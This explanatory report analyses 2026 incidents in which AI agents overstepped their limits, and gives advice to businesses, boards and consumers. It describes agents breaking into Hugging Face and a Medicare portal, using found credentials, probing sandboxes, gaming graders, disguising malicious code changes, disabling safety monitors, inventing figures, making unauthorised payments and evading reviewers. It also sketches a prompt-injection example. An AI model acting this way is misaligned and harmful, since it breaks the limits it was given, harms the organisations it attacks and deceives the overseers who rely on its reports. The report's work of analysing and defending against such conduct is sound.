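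Making sure that reviewers understand an agent's work is harder. The discussion made Demir less sure, and he settled the matter by running the code. The agents at Hugging Face also disguised what they were doing. When one proposed a change to the company's private source code, it attached an inaccurate and innocent-sounding description, according to METR's reviewers. Anyone who approves an agent's work from the agent's own summary can be misled this way. A second approval doesn't help if the agent invented the person who gave it, so a company that requires two approvals should check that both come from people it knows.

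AI tools can help a reviewer, as Claude helped Demir, but METR's experience shows the risk of relying on them. Its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check properly. One agent described the disguised code change without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the reviewers asked another agent to check this description, it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

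METR's reviewers believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their AI tools made, but the reviewers did not have that time. Schiappa is therefore right to value human judgement, but there will rarely be enough of it. Boards face a similar problem. *Critical point*, a JSE Magazine article on South African boards, quotes a warning about directors "quietly relying on AI to oversee AI".

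Authority is the easiest of the three to provide. It requires a written rule and a manager who will defend the person who uses that authority, even when the alert turns out to be false.

### A kill switch and a mostly automated SOC

Arctic Wolf's own plans involve fewer people than Schiappa's article might suggest. On October 12, the day before the article appeared, chief executive Nick Schneider told a conference in Atlanta that about 75% of the roles needed to run a security operations centre (SOC) could become "almost entirely agentic". A SOC is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to alerts. Alspach (2026), in *Arctic Wolf CEO*, reports that Schneider would leave key decisions, oversight and customer contact to people, and that he expects some customers to trust agents with more of the work than others.

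In an interview at the same conference, Schneider also said that businesses need a kill switch for agents that "go off the rails". He said they should keep it until there is "provable evidence" that models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can't or won't do things they shouldn't. The developers "don't have it figured out", he said (Alspach, 2026, *Arctic Wolf CEO Nick Schneider On Frontier AI Guardrails*). His standard is demanding, since testing can't easily prove that a model will never misbehave.

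Schneider's two positions are compatible, because agents can do most of the routine work while a person keeps the power to stop them. A person must be able to stop Arctic Wolf's own agents too, since a security agent may have wide access to customers' systems.

The plan is harder to reconcile with Schiappa's statement that "a person still has to decide what it means and what to do next". He says Arctic Wolf's agents resolve 22,000 investigations a week, many with no human involved, so in those cases a person isn't deciding what the alerts mean. Arctic Wolf has good reason to leave many investigations to agents, because having a person decide every case would be expensive. At ten minutes each, 22,000 investigations would take almost 3,700 hours, or the full working week of about 92 analysts.

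A serious alert can look routine, as the one in June did at OpenAI. An agent sorting alerts might well have closed that case. If agents handled all 22,000 investigations alone and wrongly closed one in 1,000, they would miss 22 real problems a week. Analysts could spend about 73 hours a week checking a random 2% of the closed cases and still find a mistake only about once every two weeks. Random checks are useful for estimating how often agents make mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch a particular attack.

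One partial solution is to choose cases for human review by how much damage a mistake could do, even when the agent is confident. Arctic Wolf is developing a product that may help. Schneider says it will show what each agent did and why, and let customers mark the decisions in which they want a person involved. The explanations will still need checking against separate records.

Manak Ahluwalia, whose company Aqueduct Technologies is a longtime Arctic Wolf partner, told Alspach that 75% sounds realistic. He argued that only machines can respond fast enough to machine-speed attacks, and listed correlation, analysis and verification as work for them. The first two are hard to dispute, given how late Hugging Face's staff connected their alerts. Verification is a more doubtful choice, since OpenAI's responders got that step wrong in June and Demir got it right only because he did not rely on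 what the agent told him.

Arctic Wolf sells both agents and analysts, so it can profit from arguments for automation or for human oversight. Schiappa claims that the combination resolves cases 15 times faster and produces work three times better than "the industry we came from", but he doesn't explain how the company measured this. A buyer would learn more from the share of cases that agents close alone, how often those decisions later prove wrong, and how quickly a customer can shut an agent down.

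### Duties of South African boards

Schiappa wrote for a South African audience and cites two sources of obligation for the country's boards. The Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) is binding law, which South Africa's Information Regulator enforces, while King V is a voluntary code of corporate governance. His summary of both is broadly accurate.

The law firm Werksmans explains that section 19 of POPIA requires an organisation to take measures to secure the integrity and confidentiality of the personal information it holds. The duty applies whether or not AI is involved. A company that gives an agent access to its whole customer database for a task that needs ten records would have to justify that access.

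Section 22, reproduced in Acts Online's *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013), applies when an organisation has reasonable grounds to believe that "any unauthorised person" has accessed or acquired someone's personal information. The organisation must tell the Regulator, and also the people affected unless it cannot establish who they are. It must do this as soon as reasonably possible after discovering the problem, with some allowance for the needs of police investigations. According to the Information Regulator's *Fact Sheet on security compromises* (2025), organisations must submit reports through the Regulator's online portal.

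The phrase "any unauthorised person" is hard to apply to AI agents. If a company's own agent reads medical files it should not have opened, and no human outside the company sees them, it is debatable whether an unauthorised person has accessed anything. The case for notification is much stronger if the agent copies the files to a public website. Schiappa sensibly writes only that such an agent "could raise questions" under the Act. A cautious company would take legal advice early instead of relying on the ambiguity.

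The duty to notify also applies only once an organisation discovers a breach. None of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed the intrusion, so under a rule like this they would have had nothing to report until Anthropic contacted them. A company that doesn't monitor its agents may therefore go a long time without reporting a breach, though it would still be accountable for its security measures under section 19.

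According to Chambers' legal guide *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), no South African law expressly requires boards to oversee AI, but existing laws and governance standards require it indirectly. The most specific of these standards is the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa* (2025), which applies to financial years beginning on or after January 1, 2026. It recommends that boards ensure AI is subject to "human oversight and override mechanisms" proportionate to the risk to the organisation and its stakeholders.

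This is a recommended practice, and the code states that organisations should not treat such practices as rules. Under its "apply and explain" system, an organisation that claims to follow King V applies the broad principles and explains any recommended practice it changes or leaves out. A small firm with one invoice-checking agent could reasonably do less than a bank.

The wording supports Schneider's kill switch as well as Schiappa's human overseer, since an override is a way to stop or reverse what a system does. A board could formally satisfy the wording with a switch that nobody has tested. Directors who want more could ask when staff last stopped an agent in a drill, how long it took, and whether the person on call needed permission.

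King V also recommends that boards manage the risks of outsourced technology and set minimum requirements for a provider's assurance that its controls over significant risks work. Schiappa doesn't mention this, though it applies to companies like his. A South African board that hires Arctic Wolf to monitor its systems should therefore ask for evidence that people can oversee and stop Arctic Wolf's own agents.

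## Advice to people who use AI assistants

Someone who uses an AI assistant at home has no security team or on-call engineer, and usually has to notice and stop the assistant's mistakes alone. This became a more practical problem in September, when Meta and OpenAI released assistants that keep working while the user does something else. SecurityWeek reports that Meta's Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate with other people. OpenAI's dots can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Wright (2026) writes in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI* that the dots' cute faces seem designed to contrast with the reputation OpenAI's agents earned at Hugging Face.

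### What consumer publications advised

Most of the advice is about personal assistants in general, not the breach. TechRadar's October 14 article *AI can be dangerous without being evil* does discuss the breach, as an example of what can happen when an AI agent misunderstands its instructions. That isn't quite what happened, because the July agents' own messages suggest that they understood the rules and broke them. Clear instructions are still worth writing, but they only help if the assistant obeys them.

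Five days later, CBS News and the Associated Press both looked at whether people should trust the new assistants. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said he would love the help but doesn't trust any agent now on sale with his email, bank details or health records, because he thinks the companies released them too quickly and without enough security.

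In late September, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let the AI assistant Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The Associated Press article *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address without telling him. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there.

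Robb later learned that he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed Muse would still check with him first. For another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged. A different setting might have protected his address. The lower offer clearly violated his instructions, and he could have prevented it only by approving each message or not using Muse to negotiate.

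Other articles encourage readers to hand over more chores, including Tom's Guide's *7 boring jobs you can hand to an AI agent tonight* and Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026). Fox News adds that savvy users start small. Starting small is sensible because a missed flight-price alert does little harm, but an easy task is a poor test of how an assistant behaves when it gets stuck, as the July agents did.

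### Three different risks

Kovetz worries that an assistant could exceed its instructions or that someone could exploit it. Someone could also attack the company that stores users' data, and that risk doesn't depend on how the assistant behaves.

The breach is strong evidence that a capable agent can exceed its instructions. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes how agents can combine flaws and badly configured systems "in pursuit of a single benchmark objective". The breach is weaker evidence about how often a consumer assistant would do this, because the July agents ran without the usual commercial safeguards. Robb's experience shows a milder version does happen in a consumer product.

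Users can do a lot to reduce this risk by withholding card details, since an assistant can't easily spend from a card it has never seen. They should also keep passwords out of the files and emails it can read, because the July agents used exposed credentials they found.

An assistant can also follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in something it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a fake hotel confirmation email might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the user's bank statement. The model receives the user's request and the email together as text, and may treat the stranger's line as part of the request. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that agents are especially vulnerable because they often have private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. It doubts that anyone will solve the problem soon, if ever.

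Users can learn little about prompt injection from the breach, because nobody outside tricked the July agents. The closest parallel is the message board, where text from other agents may have influenced those that joined the attack. A more relevant example is the British AI Security Institute's case, in which an agent left hidden instructions for a software maintainer's AI assistant.

Few users will spot hidden text, but they can avoid giving one assistant all the access the attack requires. An assistant that reads email but can't browse or send anything has no obvious way to leak it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation tells journalists to keep agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive information. That advice is too strict for most people, though a therapist or lawyer might reasonably follow it.

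The breach most directly shows what happens when someone attacks a company that holds users' data. Agents took a private file from one Hugging Face user's account, and the company warned that the attack had exposed user credentials, as ITPro reports. Users could do little afterwards beyond following Hugging Face's advice to replace their tokens and check their accounts.

AI companies may hold more intimate material, since people ask chatbots about their health, money, work and relationships, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* says that assistants may also generate new records about their users and store them where the users can't reach them. Meta keeps each Muse user's agent and data on a dedicated virtual machine. This should make it harder for one user's agent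 to reach another user's data, but Meta still has to protect the machines.

Users can't fix a company's security, so their main option is to share less data with it. The Ohio Attorney General suggests not telling an AI chatbot anything you wouldn't tell a stranger. This works well for a chatbot but badly for an assistant that books flights, because many bookings require a name and date of birth. EFF, a digital rights group, recommends a unique password and two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. These measures protect an account if someone steals or guesses its password, but not if an intruder is already inside the company's servers.

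AI assistants can affect even people who avoid them. Veronica Rivera, who teaches cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading your inbox also reads what friends and family sent you, even if they never agreed to it.

### What the usual precautions can do

Most precautions apply the principle of least privilege to personal accounts. The simplest is to connect fewer accounts, and Brookings warns that linking several sources of personal information can multiply the risks. Email needs the most care because many other services send password-reset links there. An attacker who misleads an assistant with access to the inbox may be able to get into accounts that the user never connected to the assistant.

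Users can't always tell what they have connected. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including his messages, without his permission. According to Grantham-Philips, Meta says this requires the user to turn on two settings, and Aten says he turned on neither. On October 2, Apple announced new controls on what agents can access on a Mac. Until those controls arrive, it is worth checking permissions in the computer's settings as well as in the assistant.

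Read-only access lets an assistant read an email or calendar account without sending, changing or deleting anything. The service enforces this limit, so it applies even if the assistant ignores its instructions. Read-only access doesn't keep the contents private if the assistant can also browse the web, because the assistant could type what it has read into an online form.

When approval is required, the software holds each payment or message until the user confirms it. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes shopping for flights and groceries with an OpenAI agent while keeping the final say over spending. Approval needs to be a setting, because typing "check with me first" only gives the assistant another instruction it might not follow. The user also has to be shown the exact recipient, wording and price, and read them every time.

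An assistant that uses a separate email address for bookings can read only the messages sent there. The user has to forward anything else it needs, and the separation fails if the assistant works in a browser that is already logged in to the main account.

A March headline in The Star (2026) advises readers not to give agents the credit card. In an earlier CBS News article on shopping agents, Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group also said he wouldn't hand one over. That is reasonable for an ordinary card but less so for a prepaid or virtual card with a spending limit, because the card provider should decline any charge above the limit, though an agent could still make a bad purchase below it. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can immediately see all its past transactions. This is true if the agent can log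 in to the card account, but a card number alone doesn't reveal past transactions.

Activity logs help people find mistakes, but only after they happen. The University of Sydney (2025) called for an easy-to-follow audit trail of everything an agent decides and does. Users should compare this record with their card statement, which the assistant can't edit.

Revoking access stops an assistant from opening an account again. It is best to do this in the settings of the email or bank account itself, since deleting the assistant's app may leave its access in place. But as Bagheri puts it, there is "no taking back" what the assistant has already seen. Users of dots can stop it from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete information it received earlier. They can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, although their rights depend on where they live. Muse lets users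 delete their message history.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to book a three-day trip to a cousin's wedding for no more than $900. She takes no precautions and gives it full access to her main email and calendar, and a credit card with a $10,000 limit.

As a precaution, she makes the calendar read-only and forwards the invitation to a separate email address. The assistant browses without logging in to her other accounts. It has a virtual card with a $900 limit, and the software requires her approval before the assistant pays or sends anything.

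| Step | Permission needed | Worst likely error without precautions | Worst likely error with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the dates | Read the calendar | It deletes or moves her appointments | It picks the wrong dates, which she can catch before paying |
| Find the venue | Read the invitation | Hostile text in another email makes it forward bank statements or a password-reset link | It leaks the invitation |
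| Compare flights and hotels | Browse the web | It enters her card details on a fake site, which charges up to $10,000 | It recommends a fake site |
| Pay | Use a card, up to $900 | It makes up to $10,000 of bookings that she can't cancel | She approves a wrong booking and loses up to $900 |
| Tell her cousin and update the calendar | None, if she does both herself | It emails her travel dates and home address to the wrong people | It drafts a message with a mistake in it |

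With these precautions, the most she could lose on the card falls from $10,000 to $900. She could lower the risk further by choosing refundable bookings and checking the seller, dates and passenger name before approving a purchase. She shouldn't count on her bank to cover the rest, since it may refuse to refund a purchase made by an assistant she authorised.

In return, she has to forward an email, approve two payments, send a message and add a calendar entry. That takes a few minutes, and a fare might go up while the assistant waits for her. The assistant still compares flights and hotels, which is the slow part.

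If a user takes only one of these precautions, it should probably be keeping the assistant out of their main inbox. They can't get leaked emails back, or cap the damage the way a spending limit does on a card. Kovetz's refusal to connect his email is therefore a good example for most people, even those willing to let an assistant pay for things.

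## Whether lessons from a laboratory test apply to ordinary businesses

When its agents misbehaved in July, OpenAI was testing how much damage its models could do, under conditions that few businesses would create. Most of the advice given since the breach assumes that AI agents in a business could behave the same way. If OpenAI's agents misbehaved only because of those conditions, a company with an invoice-checking agent has much less to worry about than security vendors suggest.

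### The case against applying the lessons

Unlike an agent that checks invoices, the July agents were assigned to break into software, so they were already attacking one target when they turned to others.

OpenAI switched off its filters for dangerous requests. It also ran the agents without the system prompt (standing instructions) that tells a commercial agent to stay within bounds, and without a second model to review risky actions. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork.

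Many of the agents also had no legitimate way to succeed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description suits the company, but the outside security executives who spoke to Alspach for CRN agreed that most businesses will use agents in very different conditions. They still think the incidents hold lessons for everyone, though most of these executives work for firms that sell help with applying those lessons.

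The objection that lessons from a laboratory test don't apply to ordinary businesses is strong when it rests on the missing safeguards. It is weaker when it rests on the unreleased model, because an agent running on the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced the attack. It is weakest when it rests on the impossible tasks, because businesses unintentionally assign such tasks all the time. When a file is missing, a link has expired or someone has changed a password, the agent has to decide whether to give up.

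### What OpenAI's safeguard experiments measured

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see how much difference its usual safeguards would have made. The test measures how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with its production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The production setup could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its starting level.

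This is the best evidence that the July behaviour depended on the laboratory setup, because the tasks were still hacking tasks. It is also a little surprising, since METR's reviewers reported that the July instructions already told agents to use only the intended flaw, and many ignored them. Perhaps a prompt about staying within bounds works better than a rule about how to pass a test, or perhaps the harness caused most of the difference, but OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects.

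OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't publish the starting rate, the number of runs or the model it tested. Its technical report attributes the result to the setup for its coding agent, Codex, in one place and to the ChatGPT setup in another. OpenAI's blog post mentions only ChatGPT. The wording "can drop" doesn't make clear whether the 100-fold drop was the typical result or the best one.

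"Less than one percent" is a share of the model's starting rate of misbehavior, not a share of all runs, so how much misbehavior remains depends on that starting rate. Suppose a company gives its agents 50,000 tasks a year, or 200 per working day. The starting rates below are invented.

| Starting rate | Cases a year at that rate | Cases a year after a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task in 5 | 10,000 | 100 |
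| 1 task in 50 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 task in 10,000 | 5 | One every 20 years |

Ordinary office work probably belongs near the bottom of this table, since few office tasks require attacking anything. But nobody has published a starting rate for office work, and the 100-fold figure comes from hacking tasks, so it may not apply.

The July numbers give a rough idea of what a fall like this might have meant for OpenAI. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, out of at least tens of thousands. If the total was 20,000, that is 3.5%, and a hundredth of that rate would be seven agents. Seven might still have been enough for the attack, because one agent started the main message board and one found the Hugging Face tokens. But so few agents would have had much less to share, and the group might never have formed. OpenAI doesn't say whether its experiments let agents influence one another, as they did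 in July.

A company that builds its own agent should be careful about applying this result to itself. If it buys access to a model and writes a two-line prompt, its setup may be closer to OpenAI's starting condition than to its production condition.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex mode in which a second model checks any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent takes it. The reviewer blocks a risky action or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The reviewer can miss a few and still stop an attack, because an attack takes many steps and the reviewer only has to block one that the agent can't do without.

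But those agents didn't know about the reviewer and had no chance to respond to it. METR found that agents spent days on ways to fool a check that didn't exist, so some would probably have tried to fool a real one. Agents also didn't need elevated permissions to use the main July message board, so auto-review might not have checked the messages there and might have caught only what came later. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate, and businesses will soon switch off a reviewer that constantly interrupts staff.

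OpenAI adds that its filters would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe. The same filters might catch an agent that starts hacking during a harmless job, but OpenAI reports a result only for ExploitGym.

### Ordinary tasks and later incidents

The main reply to the objection is that the behaviour began with tasks that didn't involve hacking. In May, agents attacked the package registry and left notes there because they were stuck on tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, involving a spreadsheet and a missing protein file.

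Training then rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

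Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, argued in September that when a grading program misses a model's cheating, it "pays out anyway", which makes the model more likely to cheat next time (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, but also that all current frontier models cheat in this way to some extent. A business that buys a model may therefore get one with some tendency to cheat.

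On September 17, OpenAI began publishing cases other than the July breach under a voluntary reporting framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one that began with a routine question about earnings in a California county. The agent used exposed credentials without permission, still couldn't find the figures, and made them up. In another case, OpenAI had told agents to use only files on their own computers, but they uploaded files to public websites so that other agents could read them. Either could happen in an ordinary business, where the second would be a data leak.

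By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 cases. In June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another agent was looking up public data for a dashboard when it accessed and changed internal systems. OpenAI didn't discover most of the 19 cases until months later.

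The Australian case is the most serious of those that began with desk research. On June 19, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to another. It broke into a Medicare statistics portal through the public reporting interface, without a password, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

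These cases show that an agent doesn't need a hacking task to start hacking. They don't answer the point about safeguards, because most involved agents in training or internal tests. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that the agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual protections of a public model. The cases also don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, but comparing the 19 cases with that total could understate the problem, because some cover behaviour that happened many times and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

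Two later incidents were closer to normal business use. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. In July, the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol deleted some users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The OECD's entry, an AI-generated summary, attributes the deletions to the model misinterpreting instructions and permissions. That is a different failure from looking for a way around a control, though the difference may not matter to a business that loses its data.

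None of these cases shows a commercial agent, with its usual safeguards on, breaking into another organisation during ordinary work. For now, a business has more reason to expect a deleted database, an invented figure or an unauthorised payment than a repeat of the July breach.

### Two ways a business is exposed

The argument so far concerns a company's own agents exceeding their limits. Someone else's agents can also attack a company, even if it uses no AI.

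The objection about laboratory conditions mostly fails for deliberate attacks, because attackers can choose the conditions. A criminal can run a model without safeguards, tell it to hack and leave it working for as long as the money lasts. The July test is therefore a fairly good guide to a determined attacker, even though it is a poor guide to an invoice checker. Potential victims can take little comfort from OpenAI's safeguard experiments, because OpenAI's prompts and reviewers don't control models that other people run. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match these capabilities soon. The ransomware and Google cases from November, in which criminals deliberately used agents, are more direct evidence than any laboratory test.

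Hugging Face is a slightly unusual victim because its servers process files that strangers upload, which gave the agents their way in. Most companies don't have that opening. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, is a more typical victim. An agent researching a question found a flaw in the agency's public website.

The agency also learned of the breach late. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 but didn't write to the agency until September 10, almost 12 weeks after the breach. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for about 36 hours. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's main cybersecurity officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. A company can reduce delays on its own side by making sure that someone reads its security inbox every day and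 knows whom to call, though it can't make an AI developer write sooner.

The Medicare case is also relevant to the first exposure, from OpenAI's side. A company that sends an agent to do research on the open web could find that the agent has broken into someone else's system. The company would then have to notify the victim and might face a lawsuit.

Much of the advice in earlier sections helps against both exposures, so a company can start following it without deciding which is more likely.

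| Control | Against the company's own agents | Against someone else's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound access | Keeps an agent away from systems it doesn't need | Makes it harder for an intruder to fetch tools or send out data |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits what an agent can do when it oversteps | Limits what a stolen credential can open, and for how long |
| Decoy credentials | Reveals an agent that is using logins it found | Reveals an intruder doing the same |
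| Alerts that on-call staff may act on | Lets staff pause the agent | Lets staff cut off the intruder |
| Prompt patching | Removes known ways out of a sandbox | Removes known ways in |
| Approval before actions that are hard to reverse | Gives a person time to refuse | Little use: an intruder won't ask |
| Inventory of agents | Tells responders what to stop | Helps them tell an intruder from an approved agent |
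| The provider's safeguards | Reduces misbehaviour, perhaps greatly | None if the attacker uses a model without them |

The measures in the first five rows would be worth having even if the company's own agents never misbehaved. The objection therefore matters less in practice for these measures, because a sceptic who thinks the July incident has no bearing on invoice checkers still has a reason to restrict outbound access and shorten the life of credentials. It matters more for approvals, which take staff time every day and mainly guard against the company's own agents. A company could reasonably require few approvals at first and add more if its agents start to overstep.

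Prompt injection combines the two exposures, because an outsider's attack runs with whatever access the company gave its own agent. Narrow permissions help regardless of who is to blame.

### Relying on a provider's safeguards

Few businesses can retrain a model or watch its reasoning, so they depend on the company that sells it. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint told Alspach that businesses can't expect AI providers to police themselves "in the way that every organization wants to", because each organisation tolerates different risks. For example, a provider's general rule about which payments are acceptable won't suit both a bank and a bakery.

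In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, researchers at METR and Redwood say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra called securing test environments alone a losing battle. Cotra compares the July agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. Cotra wants AI companies and governments to agree on uniformly enforced minimum standards so that developers stop producing models that are motivated to cheat.

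Cotra was talking about AI laboratories, whose agents are the most capable and have the most reason to cheat on tests. A business agent with a modest task and a clear way to report failure should be easier to contain. But the argument still means that a buyer's safety depends partly on training the buyer can't inspect. OpenAI says it is now teaching models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to leave exposed credentials alone. If this works, customers will benefit without doing anything, but they have no good way to check it themselves, and METR's reviewers did not assess it.

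Customers may not hear about failures either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like these. The same article reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning can reveal about misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so a safeguard that worked on one model may work less well on its successor. A customer that upgrades might see no sign of the change.

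A provider's safeguards can also fail together. The system prompt, the harness and the automatic reviewer all come from one company, and the reviewer may miss the same problems as the model it reviews. In the most recent of OpenAI's 19 cases, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

The safeguards are still worth using, because a 100-fold reduction, even a preliminary one, is more than most companies could achieve alone. A small business without security staff will probably be safer using a provider's finished product with auto-review switched on than using an agent it has assembled itself. It should also add at least one control that the provider doesn't run, such as a firewall rule or a spending limit at the bank. Larger customers can ask which safeguards apply when they connect to the model through their own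 software, and can specify in the contract how soon the provider must report misbehaviour that affects them.

A company can also test its own setup by giving the agent an impossible task in a copy of the real working environment. It might ask for a total from a file that doesn't exist and leave a decoy password in a nearby folder. The agent should report that the file is missing. If it tries the password or invents the total, it isn't ready for real work.

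A few clean runs don't prove much, however. An agent that misbehaves in 3% of runs would still have 100 clean runs in a row about one time in 20, so 100 clean runs are reasonable evidence only that the rate is below 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, and the company would have to repeat them whenever the provider changes the model.
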